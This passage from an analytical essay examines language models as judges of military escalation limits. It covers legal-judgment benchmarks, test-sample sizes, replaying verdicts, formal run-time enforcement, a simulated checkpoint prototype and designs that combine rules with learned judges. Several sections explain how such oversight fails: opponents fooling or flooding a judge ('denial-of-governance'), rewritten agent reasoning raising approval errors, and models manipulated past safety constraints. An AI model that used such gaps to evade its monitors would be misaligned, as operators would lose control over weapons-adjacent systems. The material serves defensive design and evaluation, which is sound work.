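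Uniform answers help a commander predict what his own boats will do, but they can hide a real dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that when the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", he implicitly assumed that there was one correct answer and that the model could supply it. The Thai experiment suggests that if a navy picks the model that agrees most often with a panel of its officers, it will get the majority's reading of "provocative" and will probably never hear the minority's. Captain Carlson, who correctly took Flight 655 for an airliner, could easily have been in such a minority.

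### Too rigid or too free

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models judging criminal cases follow the letter of the law whatever the circumstances or make the opposite error of relying on grounds that the law does not contain. The dataset has 256 real cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images, documents, statutes and precedents. For each case, lawyers wrote out three judgments: the one the court gave, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that argued from unsupported legal grounds. The models saw everything except the outcome. For the 128 cases kept for evaluation, the table counts how often each model's decision was closest to each of the three judgments.

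| Model | The court's judgment | The rigid one | The ungrounded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |

The first three are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and they erred mostly towards unsupported grounds. The four commercial models erred towards the statute, though Gemini's split of seven to five is too close to show much. Tu and colleagues attribute the reversal to scale. But DeepSeek's model erred in the same direction as the other two open models despite having about ten times as many total parameters, so scale may not fully explain the reversal.

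The scoring compared only the outcome and the length of the sentence, so a model that reasoned soundly to an unusually light sentence could count as ungrounded. The recordings were also public, so the outcomes may have been in some models' training data, although Tu and colleagues disguised the people involved.

An older experiment found the same rigidity. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case came from the Yugoslav tribunal that tried Gotovina (Posner and Saran 2025, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*). The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, as law students had, and no rewording of its instructions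 made it behave more like the judges.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a second experiment, which Posner described in a lecture in April 2026. Human judges and language models had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got facts or law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

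Whether rigidity is a fault depends on the judge's purpose. Schauer argued for rules because he thought some officials should not have the power to make exceptions, and a model that sticks to precedent suits that purpose. It is much less suited to cases like the sailor overboard, where breaking a common rule would benefit everyone concerned. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, tested four models on moral cases of this kind. In one, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a collaborator whom nobody can reach. Models told to reason from rules did badly on these hard cases. When told to imagine what the people affected would agree to, they were almost always right, and they remained nearly perfect on easy cases where the rule should hold. However, they also produced much more text, which takes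 time.

Instructions can make at least some newer models apply a rule less rigidly, at least in cases where the researchers wrote the answers themselves. Imagining what the parties would agree to also requires knowing what each one wants. A colleague with a locked file probably wants the project to succeed, but a rival navy may be hiding what it wants.

### From a courtroom to a strait

Several of these results reflect how language models work, so they would probably hold at sea too. A model applying a standard in a military system would also learn from training how to interpret vague words, and its answers might change after an update. Copies of the same model would share its mistakes. The high scores are much less likely to hold at sea.

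Judging hostile intent means predicting what somebody is about to do, often within a minute, whereas a criminal court can take months to decide what somebody did. The courts' cases also came with a prepared file, which strongly affected the results. Tu and colleagues built software in which copies of a model establish the facts for each element of the offence before another copy gives judgment. The software raised the number of cases in which Qwen's judgment came closest to the court's from 70 to 109. When they replaced the recordings with written descriptions, the number fell to 84.

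A language model judging threats on a warship would also depend on the description it was given. Even an excellent model might have called Flight 655 a threat if it had received the Vincennes crew's account, in which the aircraft was descending towards the ship and ignoring warnings. The ship's own altitude data would have shown the model that the aircraft was climbing. The source of the description may matter more than the choice of model.

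JusticeAxis could also treat the court's decision as the right answer. Whether a manoeuvre is provocative depends on how the foreign captain who sees it reacts, and navies have no comparable record of that reaction. A model trained to agree with American officers learns what Americans expect to provoke other people. It is also unclear how a bias towards the government would affect a model's judgments in a dispute between two governments.

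A military experiment would need officers from more than one country, cases with sensor errors, and time limits. The battlefield prototype in the next section uses a model as a judge, but the courtroom scores provide little evidence of how accurate that model would be.

### How many escalations make a test?

People can test a language model's judgment by sampling its verdicts, as every experiment above did, but they cannot check every case it might face, because the possible descriptions are endless. Sampling can therefore give only probabilistic assurance that a system will comply with the law, which Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) distinguish from formal guarantees in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*.

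The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. Suppose the judge misses a share p of escalatory proposals. The chance that it catches all of N independent ones is (1 − p)^N. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a clean run that would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening at that rate:

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

N is 299 for a miss rate of 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. The 3/N formula used earlier approximates this one. A single miss raises the N for a 1 per cent miss rate from 299 to 473.

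Testing only escalatory proposals takes far fewer cases than the three million tests that the drone boat seemed to need, because that figure assumed ordinary proposals, almost all of them harmless. If one proposal in 10,000 is escalatory, a 1 per cent miss rate among the escalatory ones means one miss in a million proposals, so 299 well-chosen escalatory cases could replace the three million tests. The navy would also need to test harmless cases, since a judge that blocked every proposal would never miss an escalation.

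The hard part is finding 299 test cases. JusticeAxis drew on courts in 18 countries and kept 128 cases for evaluation. Getting all 128 right would have ruled out only error rates above 2.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 got eight wrong, which is consistent with a true error rate of 3 to 12 per cent. Relevant military cases are likely to be scarcer than criminal cases, which courts hear every day. The Indian and Chinese armies, for example, went 45 years without either acknowledging a shot on their frontier. If officers spend two hours judging each case, as in the first section's example, labelling 2,995 cases would take 5,990 hours, about twice as long as that example allowed for training the model.

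Testers could get more cases from a few real encounters by writing variants of each, but the variants would not be independent. Suppose they write 100 versions of each of 30 encounters, and the judge's errors on versions of the same encounter have a correlation of 0.5. The 3,000 cases then provide about as much information as 59 independent ones, enough to rule out a miss rate above 5 per cent. Simulated encounters have a similar weakness if they all reflect one team's idea of how a foreign captain behaves.

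The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the sample, which is less safe to assume when there is an adversary. A test set drawn from incidents on the India–China border between 1976 and May 2020 would have contained plenty of scuffles and no killings. A judge could have scored perfectly on it without being tested on a deadly clash like the one at Galwan. A rate of one miss in a thousand is also only an average, so it gives little reassurance if an opponent can find a case the judge misses and repeat it. People can also manipulate language models, and He and colleagues note that many such attempts get past a model's safety constraints.

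The navy could get closer to full coverage by limiting what the judge can read. If the judge were given only 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be 1,048,576 possible cases, and a frozen model answering one per second would finish them in about 12 days. The navy would then have a complete table of verdicts, like Diver's tables for pilots, and could search it for absurd ones. Officers would still have to decide which verdicts were right, and the judge could not consider anything the 20 facts left out, such as a man in the water. Adding facts would reduce these omissions, but covering every combination of 40 facts would take about 35,000 years at the same rate.

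A test result also applies only to the version tested. Retesting after an update takes little work, because the navy can reuse the old cases and the officers' labels for them. But if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same 299 cases, passing them is no longer evidence of how it will handle a new one, so the navy has to keep some cases secret from the developers.

### Replaying a verdict and explaining it

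Replaying a trained model's verdict mostly requires good record-keeping, but explaining what produced the verdict remains an unsolved problem. The criticism that such models are opaque judges conflates the two.

To replay a language model's verdict, investigators need the frozen model, the logged inputs, the exact text of the standard and the instructions, and the starting value for any random choices. Even then, tiny rounding differences between processors can occasionally change a close verdict, so it is safest to keep the original hardware and software too. All this is difficult when the model runs as an online service. Two of the 26 models that Patel and colleagues list have names ending in "latest", a label that a supplier can move to a newer version. A navy can store an open-weight model itself, but open-weight models did worst on JusticeAxis. The navy would have to accept a weaker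 model, support it with software like Tu and colleagues', or persuade a commercial developer to supply a frozen copy.

Posner shares the first section's doubt about a model's written reasons. He said in his lecture that models produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". This is an expert's observation, not an experimental result, though it fits the way a model writes, one word at a time.

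Designers can at least make a model's reasons checkable. Tu and colleagues' software rejects a judgment unless every fact in its reasoning traces to an established finding and the reasoning covers every element of the offence. This should catch invented facts, but it would not catch a verdict that the model reached on some other basis and then supported with true facts.

Changing one input and rerunning the case is a stronger check than reading the model's stated reasons. Posner and Saran tested whether sympathy affected GPT-4o's decisions by changing the defendant's character and keeping the rest of the case the same. An investigator could do the same with a logged naval encounter. If changing the warship's flag reverses the verdict, but the stated reasons include only speed and distance, those reasons omit a factor that affected the decision. For an encounter described by 20 yes-or-no facts,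 flipping each fact and each pair of facts would take 210 reruns.

Defenders of machine-learned judges argue, with good reason, that human judges are opaque too. Sympathy influenced the federal judges, and Posner described a gap between how courts justify decisions in public and how they actually make them. Several of the Vincennes's crew sincerely remembered a descent that never happened. A carefully preserved model can be rerun with one fact changed, which nobody can do with Captain Rogers's decision, and its explanations may be no worse than a person's.

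Opaque reasoning is easier to tolerate in an officer than in a model, partly because a court martial can question and punish him, and he knows this when he decides. His superiors have also watched him for years outside planned tests, and being human themselves, they have some sense of how he will behave in a new situation. They have much less evidence of how a model will behave after it handles 299 test cases without an error, because its mistakes may not resemble a person's.

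Officers also differ from one another. Rogers and Carlson watched the same aircraft and reached opposite conclusions, and Rogers might have waited if Carlson had objected. If both ships had used the same frozen model and given it the same description, the second ship's verdict would not have been an independent check on the first.

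## Rules of engagement written for machines to check

Engineers can write each condition of a limit so exactly that an ordinary program can test it, a method known as formal specification. A limit written this way leaves out words like "provocative" that a model would have to interpret. In run-time enforcement, a program checks each proposed act against the specification and blocks any act that would break it.

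### From an order to a formula

Suppose a commander orders "no weapon release within 5 km of the line unless authorised in the last ten minutes". In temporal logic, a notation for stating when things must be true, the order becomes

□ (release ∧ d < 5 → ◆[0,10] authorised)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every moment of the mission |
| release | The system releases a weapon at this moment |
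| ∧ | And |
| d < 5 | The launcher is less than 5 km from the line |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true as well |
| ◆[0,10] | At some moment in the last ten minutes |
| authorised | An officer gave an authorisation at that moment |

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes operators that refer to future times, for example to require that a vehicle always keep a minimum distance from an obstacle. The ◆ operator refers to past times and is used here because the authorisation has to come before the release.

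Writing the formula forces the drafter to settle points that the sentence leaves open. The distance could be the launcher's or the target's, which is the gap that the imagined patrol at Galwan could have exploited. The formula above also contains a mistake. If an officer authorises a release at 12:00 and cancels it at 12:03, a release at 12:05 still satisfies the formula, because there was an authorisation in the last ten minutes. A corrected version is

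□ (release ∧ d < 5 → (¬cancelled S[0,10] authorised))

Here ¬ means "not" and S means "since", so the right side now requires an authorisation in the last ten minutes and no cancellation since then. This version still lets one authorisation cover any number of weapons and any target.

A short program can enforce the formula. It stores the times of the latest authorisation and cancellation, reads the distance whenever the weapon's software requests a release, and passes the request on only if the formula would stay true. This works because a single forbidden release makes the formula false at once. Nobody could catch a breach of "a report eventually follows every incident", because the report might still be coming. Adding a 60-minute deadline would make a breach detectable.

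### Allowing for sensor error

The program has only a measurement of the distance. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 metres, a launcher just inside the 5 km limit will appear to be outside it about half the time. A common remedy is to add a margin of three standard deviations, here 300 metres, which moves the program's threshold to 5.3 km. The table gives the chance that the program treats the launcher as outside the zone.

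| True distance | Threshold of 5.0 km | Threshold of 5.3 km |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 km | 16% | 0.003% |
| Just under 5.0 km | 50% | 0.13% |
| 5.2 km | 98% | 16% |
| 5.5 km | Almost 100% | 98% |

At the edge of the zone, the margin cuts the chance of a wrong reading from one in two to about one in 740. But it also causes more false blocks just outside the zone. At 5.2 km, the program will require an authorisation 84 per cent of the time, although the order does not require one.

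The figure of one in 740 applies to a single reading. If the weapon's software repeats its request every second for ten minutes, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one request gets through is 56 per cent. Averaging several readings could help, but not much if the error drifts slowly. An opponent who broadcasts false satellite signals might shift the reading by kilometres. No allowance for random error would cover such a shift, or the 19 kilometres between the Indian and Chinese versions of the line at Depsang.

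Engineers can state these assumptions in a probabilistic contract, a guarantee that holds with a stated probability under stated conditions. For this program, they might specify that if position errors are random with a standard deviation of at most 100 metres, a launcher inside the zone will appear to be outside it in no more than one reading in 740. An investigator could then check separately whether the sensors met the condition and whether the program stayed within the promised error rate.

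### What a proof establishes

For a program this short, engineers can prove that it never passes on a request when the measured distance is below 5.3 km and there is no valid authorisation. The proof covers every possible sequence of inputs, which no sample of test cases can do for a learned judge. The proof does not show that the measurement was correct, that a real officer sent the authorisation, or that the formula serves its purpose, since a missile fired from 6 km could start a war just as easily.

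An experiment with aviation rules had similar limits. Sogokon and colleagues describe how Webster's team used a model checker, a program that explores every state a mathematical model can reach, to test an uncrewed aircraft's control system against the Rules of the Air. The team formalised three passages from the rules, which run to about 15,000 words. One passage requires aircraft approaching head-on to turn right if there is "danger of collision", so somebody had to decide what counts as danger before the checking could start. Sogokon and colleagues stress that the results of such checks depend on translating the passages correctly and on the model matching the real aircraft.

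### Ten commands at a simulated checkpoint

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, left that kind of decision to a language model. Their prototype runs a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. It has 30 written rules: ten rules of engagement, ten on workflow and ten on what each machine may do. A command goes through these steps:

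1. Software compares the wording of the command with the 30 rules and picks the three most similar.
2. A language model receives the command, those three rules and the current state of the machines, and writes a plan in a fixed format.
3. A judge, which is the same model with different instructions, checks the plan against the rules.
4. The machines carry out an approved plan, and the judge uses their new positions to check that they did.

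Solanki and colleagues gave four small open-weight models the same ten commands and scored the results both by the judge's verdict and by a strict count that required every action and every rule to be satisfied. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten by both measures. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight according to the judge and seven on the strict count. The table gives the success rates according to the judge.

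| Type of command | Gemma | LLaMA | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Unknown vehicle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recovery after an incident or a lost drone | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Several events at once | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Conflict with a rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Gemma was also the fastest, averaging 4.17 seconds from command to completion, while Qwen averaged 6.79. A car approaching at 50 kilometres an hour covers 58 metres in 4.17 seconds.

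These samples are small. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent, and LLaMA's two scores differ by a single command. The simulation also had no sensor noise and no opponent.

A larger problem is that none of the ten commands called for force. The explicit test of a forbidden order was "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", which breaks a workflow rule to keep at least one machine at each gate. The other rules let drones observe, ground vehicles block the way and robots give warnings, so nothing at the checkpoint appears to be armed. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the models would obey the rule on lethal force.

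Some models followed the order but left other gates uncovered. This failed the strict count, though Solanki and colleagues note that the judge could still accept the result if monitoring continued overall. A program can count the machines at each gate, so no judge was needed here.

The prototype's method of selecting rules could also miss a relevant one. Part of the similarity score is the share of words that the command and the rule have in common. An order to "fire on the vehicle at the west gate" shares no words with the rule restricting lethal force, so that rule would score zero on this part, while the rule about covering every gate would score higher. The other part compares the text more loosely and might still select the lethal force rule, but it is not guaranteed to. Since all 30 rules fit on about two pages, the designers could have given the planner the whole list.

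### Standards hidden inside the rules

The ten rules of engagement leave a lot for the model to decide, although they look exact and six of them are labeled "critical".

| Rule of engagement, shortened | What a program could check | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No lethal or violent force unless sensors confirm hostile intent | Whether the planned act uses force | What shows hostile intent, and how much evidence confirms it |
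| 2. Identify unknown vehicles and people before escalating | Whether the log contains an identification | What counts as escalating |
| 3. Attempt de-escalation before containment or force | Whether a robot gave a warning | Whether that was a real attempt |
| 4. Keep a standoff distance until identity and intent are verified | The distance, once somebody supplies a figure | Intent |
| 5. Operators cannot override safety or the rules | Which instruction takes priority | Whether an instruction conflicts with a vague rule |
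| 6. Do not pursue people beyond the perimeter without authorisation | Position and authorisation | Very little, perhaps whether a movement is a pursuit |
| 7. Stay out of restricted zones unless there is a verified threat | Position | What counts as a threat |
| 8. Only observe and report if noncombatants may be present | The type of action | How much suspicion is enough |
| 9. Justify potentially harmful acts with current sensor data | The age of the data | Whether the data justify the act |
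| 10. If intent is ambiguous, monitor defensively | The type of action | When intent is ambiguous |

The first rule has the form of the 5 km order, a ban followed by "unless". In temporal logic it becomes

□ (force → hostile intent confirmed)

A program could enforce this rule perfectly, but the proof of compliance would hold even if a coin toss decided whether hostile intent was "confirmed". The crew of the Vincennes would have marked it as confirmed for Iran Air 655, the airliner they shot down in 1988. Hostile intent is a standard inside the rule, and whoever sets the predicate's value still has to apply it.

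Some of the 30 rules also conflict. One workflow rule requires a machine at each gate at all times, while another allows the system to redeploy all the machines if a confirmed threat requires it. The workflow for unknown vehicles includes a warning, but the eighth rule of engagement permits only observing and reporting if noncombatants may be present, which is possible with almost any unknown vehicle.

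### Exceptions and their order

Formal tools can find many such conflicts before a system goes into use. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built an enforcement program for a care robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet. Their checks include a search for rules that would require the robot to open and close the same door at the same time.

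Each of the robot's nine rules has a default action, and most have exceptions that begin with "unless". A rule with two exceptions has the form "if A, do X; unless B, in which case do Y; unless C, in which case do Z". The robot does X if A is true and B is false, Y if A and B are true and C is false, and Z if all three are true. A later exception therefore applies only if the earlier ones do.

When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise unless an exception applies. Under the first exception, it encourages a patient who did too few repetitions. Under the second, it asks for the patient's preferences if it has already encouraged them. Under the last, it stops the session and calls a nurse if the exercises have caused physical problems. Because the robot checks each exception only if the previous one applies, a patient who finishes every repetition but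 is in pain gets the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid needless interruptions and left severe problems to the robot's other software. If a military drafter added "unless the vehicle is an ambulance" to the end of a similar list, it might protect only ambulances that had already met every earlier exception.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the program on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it chose the expected action every time. The delay averaged 76.1 milliseconds, including 1.68 milliseconds to evaluate the rules. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses but was under 300 milliseconds at about 300 clauses. This is good evidence that a machine can apply a moderately long list of rules and exceptions quickly. But the test software supplied the conditions, so the test didn't measure how well a robot can tell whether a patient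 is in pain.

The program also cannot help where nobody has written a rule. One of the four experts who reviewed the list helped add a rule for a patient who complains of being tired.

### Putting a figure on a judgment

The care robot treats a room as "too warm" at 26 °C or above. Engineers at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, took the same approach to a term that is harder to define. They replaced the duty of "reasonable care" with five rules and a mathematical model that defines terms such as a minimum safe distance. Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that these rules focus on keeping a car from causing an accident, when the aim should be to avoid accidents altogether. An escalation limit with the same fault would let a navy show that its boat had broken no rule in a clash the boat could have prevented.

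Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, applied the approach to targeting law in 2022. Their proportionality test is

IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the military advantage and p is the highest acceptable ratio. An attack that passes is "legal". They do not supply p or a unit of military advantage. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, and it makes no claim about whether anyone could build the system.

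Two of their other formulas show how easily a translation can go wrong. One covers the legal duty to minimise civilian harm as far as feasible, and it picks the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose one attack would kill two civilians for an advantage of 4 units, and another would kill ten for an advantage of 40. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.25, so the formula picks the attack that kills ten. Commanders may take military success into account, but a duty to minimise harm should not favour the deadlier option whenever the target is valuable enough.

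The second formula covers the duty to choose the less dangerous of two targets that offer a similar advantage. It selects target x if the advantages are similar and attacking x would cause less harm, and otherwise selects target y. Taken literally, the formula selects y whenever the advantages are very different, even if attacking y would achieve almost nothing and kill far more people. Kwik and colleagues presumably did not intend this, and a revision could easily correct it, but engineers could prove that a program obeyed the faulty version exactly.

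### Checks outside the model

Run-time enforcement is attractive partly because nobody has to predict what a language model will propose. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices to see whether they suit AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and choose their own tools. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices, all of which agents weaken. For example, an agent that stores memories is no longer quite the system tested a week earlier. They concluded that the existing evidence cannot support broad claims about how such systems behave, but that narrower claims, including one about constraints that software enforces at run time, remain possible if the methods mature.

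The 5 km formula fits that description, because it applies to a release request whatever memory or reasoning produced it. But it covers only acts that pass through the checking program. The Pentagon launched its Agent Network in June 2026 to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The formula would not stop an agent from recommending a reckless strike, because a recommendation is not a request to release a weapon.

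*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes a broader check called a legal interlock. It compares each act of an agent with clauses that the agent's owner has approved, then allows the act, denies it, escalates it to a person or forwards it to a central system. A learned component can make this decision stricter but cannot turn a denial into permission. In military use, the rules of engagement and the mission plan would become clauses. A chip inside a drone could enforce them without a radio link, and the drone's authority would be limited to the area and time set in the plan.

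The drafter can keep a vague standard and pair it with an exact clause that requires something different. In one example, an agent must act "as a good agent" and call home for instructions five times a day. The interlock enforces the calls, and a person or court can later decide whether the agent was good. This is more honest than defining goodness as five calls a day. However, an agent can pass the exact check and still violate the standard, unless the owner has a person or a model assess whether an act meets the standard before the agent carries it out.

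Blycha and colleagues leave judgments of distinction and proportionality to commanders and legal officers. They had no results in November 2026 because their simulations were still running. As indirect evidence, they cite a study in which Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues placed ten language models behind the same fixed layer of checks. The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates fell from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. This suggests that fixed checks can make different models behave more alike, but the study did not test machines that act in the world.

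### How much judgment a rule requires

Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following rules is much harder than advocates of autonomous weapons assume. Legal rules range from concrete instructions to abstract principles, they use words whose meaning depends on a community's norms, and they have to be understood in relation to one another. His example is a duty in Additional Protocol I to take "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. This rule can be very strict or very loose, depending on how one interprets "reasonable". People handle such words so easily that they overlook the skill involved. Schieman does not claim that machines can never acquire this skill.

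The objection applies to some predicates more than others. A useful test is to ask what would settle a disagreement about whether a predicate is true.

| Kind of predicate | What would settle a disagreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | An instrument or a log, within a known error | Distance to the line; minutes since an authorisation; machines at a gate |
| Inferable | A fact that exists but that the machine must work out from indirect signs | Whether an aircraft is an airliner; whether a driver is armed |
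| Evaluative | No further fact, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree | "Reasonable", "excessive", "provocative" |

Schieman's objection is strongest against evaluative terms such as "reasonable" and has little force against measurable ones. A program that compares a distance with 5.3 km does not need to understand the law, because people applied their own understanding when they chose the distance and defined "release". Schieman himself says that a machine cannot disobey a command such as "if the value is 1, write 0".

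Inferable predicates fall in between. The Patriot, for example, used broad missile criteria to try to infer what an object was from how it flew. A machine would handle such predicates better if it understood the context, but testers can often find out the truth afterwards and count the errors. To count errors on an evaluative predicate, they must first choose whose opinion counts as correct.

"Hostile intent" involves both fact and judgment. What another captain plans to do is a fact, although his opponents may never learn it. Deciding whether the threat is imminent, and how certain a commander must be before firing, requires judgment. Better sensors could therefore improve the evidence for hostile intent without ever "confirming" it in the way the checkpoint's first rule requires.

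Of the ten rules of engagement at the checkpoint, only the sixth, on pursuit, depends almost entirely on measurable conditions. Rewriting the others to use such conditions would make them easier to check but would also permit acts they were meant to prevent. The 5 km order partly avoids this problem by using the word "authorised". An officer makes the judgment, and the machine checks only whether and when she made it. The log will show that she authorised the release at 12:00, but not whether she had looked at the target first.

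## Five ways to combine a rule with case-by-case judgment, compared on one example

The 5 km order, with its clause on authorisation, combines a rule with judgment. Courts have long created such combinations. *Surveying the Forms of Doctrine on the Bright Line Balancing Test* examines rules with escape hatches, rules with exceptions and tests that weigh several factors, and argues that choosing among them is mainly a question of technique.

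The drone boat could use any of five hybrids.

| Design | What happens when the boat proposes a manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| Add-only judge | A fixed rule and a learned judge both check it, and either can block it |
| Override judge | The rule checks it, and the judge may lift the rule's block |
| Referral | If the manoeuvre triggers the rule, the boat waits for a person to decide |
| Verdict table | The boat looks up a verdict that a learned judge gave, and officers reviewed, before deployment |
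| Later review | The boat follows the rule; a board later judges its conduct by a standard and turns its rulings into new rules |

The add-only judge and the override judge could be the same model attached to the same rule, differing only in what happens when the rule and the model give different answers.

### Ten thousand manoeuvres

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet of drone boats proposes 10,000 manoeuvres, of which 200 are escalatory and 9,800 are harmless. The distance rule alone would miss 40 of the escalatory manoeuvres (20 per cent) and falsely block 490 of the harmless ones (5 per cent). The learned judge alone would miss 10 (5 per cent) and falsely block 98 (1 per cent). Suppose also that the errors are independent, so the judge does no worse on the manoeuvres that the rule gets wrong.

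With an add-only judge, an escalatory manoeuvre goes ahead only if the rule and the judge both miss it, which happens 200 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 2 times. A harmless manoeuvre goes ahead only if both allow it, which gives 9,800 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 583 false blocks.

With an override judge, a block stands only if both the rule and the judge would block the manoeuvre. The boats therefore carry out 200 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.95) = 48 escalatory manoeuvres, but false blocks fall to 9,800 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 5.

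| Limit | Missed escalations | False blocks | Misses if the judge comes to miss half | Misses if the judge never blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 40 | 490 | 40 | 40 |
| Learned judge alone | 10 | 98 | 100 | 200 |
| Add-only judge | 2 | 583 | 20 | 40 |
| Override judge | 48 | 5 | 120 | 200 |

The last two columns show what happens if the judge gets worse after testing, for example because its supplier updates it or an opponent finds a way to fool it.

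### Why the rule caps missed escalations

With an add-only judge, every manoeuvre that goes ahead has passed the rule. The boats therefore can't miss more than the 40 escalations that the rule misses, even if the judge never blocks anything. This limit holds whether or not the errors are independent. If the rule and the judge both relied on the same faulty position data, their errors might overlap completely, and the add-only design would miss 10 escalations instead of 2, which is still no more than the judge would miss alone.

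An override judge cannot block anything the rule allows, so the boats miss at least 40 escalations even if the judge is perfect. Each block the judge wrongly lifts adds another missed escalation, and if it lifts every block, the boats have no limit.

The cap also holds without any testing of the judge, though only data on real encounters could show that it stands at 40.

Richard and colleagues concluded that language models acting as judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. An override judge certifies manoeuvres that the rule would have stopped, which is the use they warned against. They were cautious partly because of an experiment they cite on judges that assess AI agents, which found that rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions could raise the false-positive rate, such as approvals of failed work, by up to 90 per cent. A navy could reduce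 that risk by showing the judge the proposed manoeuvre and the sensor data but not the navigation software's explanation.

The figure of 40 depends on which manoeuvres the boats propose, though, and an opponent can influence that. If the opponent learns to create situations in which half of the escalatory manoeuvres take place outside 500 metres, the rule will miss 100 and the cap will rise to 100. A working add-only judge would still catch all but five.

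A cap also does little if its rule tests the wrong thing. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, put a layer of fixed rules around software that answers questions about British financial regulation. One rule sends a question to a human if the answer cites no regulation. With a weak baseline program and 12 test questions, the layer cut unsafe actions from 33 to 8 per cent. In two trials with a small language model, the layer never intervened. The model cited something in every answer it gave, and when it failed to refer a question it should have referred, it usually gave no answer for the rule to check. With only eight questions each, the trials illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

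### What the extra blocks cost

The add-only judge prevents 38 escalations that the rule alone misses, but adds 93 false blocks. Most navies would probably accept that trade-off. Keeping the rule is harder to justify once the navy has a good judge. The judge alone misses 10 escalations and falsely blocks 98 manoeuvres. Adding the rule prevents eight of those 10 escalations but adds 485 false blocks, or about 61 for each escalation prevented.

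If a false block wastes an hour of patrol, 61 of them are worth accepting to avoid a clash between navies. The rule also protects against the judge getting worse. If the judge comes to miss half of the escalations, the number of false blocks for each escalation prevented falls to about six.

But a false block can cause an escalation. Suppose a boat loses power and drifts towards a warship. Its engines restart, but the judge treats sudden acceleration near warships as provocative and blocks the turn that would take the boat clear. If more than one in 61 false blocks led to an escalation, the fleet would cause fewer escalations with the judge alone than with the add-only design. If more than about one in 13 did, even the override judge would do better than the add-only design.

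Designers therefore have to decide what a blocked boat does instead. Stopping, holding course and turning away can each be dangerous in some situations.

The add-only judge could also falsely block all 9,800 harmless manoeuvres, because the rule doesn't limit how many blocks it adds, whereas an override judge can't raise false blocks above the rule's 490. This matters because an opponent who can't make the boats attack may settle for making them useless. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposes a framework for governing military AI agents, calls such an attack "denial-of-governance". An attacker might feed in strange data to trigger restrictions, or fake evidence that a good sensor has been compromised, so that the agents discard what they learned from it.

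Operators could at least notice the attack. In the example, the add-only design normally blocks 198 escalatory and 583 harmless manoeuvres, about 8 per cent of the total, so a jump to 50 per cent would stand out. They should not program the boats to ignore the judge when blocks surge, because an opponent could then switch the judge off by provoking enough of them. A person would have to decide whether the boats were under attack or in an unusually dangerous situation.

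### Asking a person

Under the referral design, a person reviews every manoeuvre the rule would otherwise block, of which 160 are escalatory and 490 are harmless. Reviewing these 650 cases at two minutes each takes about 22 hours. One officer could do this over a month of patrols, but the fleet would need 22 officers if all the cases arrived within an hour. American casualty cut-offs also worked by referral, although planners usually had more time to prepare a strike.

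Nobody sees the 40 escalations that the rule misses. If the officers are exactly as accurate as the learned judge, the result is 48 missed escalations and five false blocks, the same as with an override judge, because the officers do the same job.

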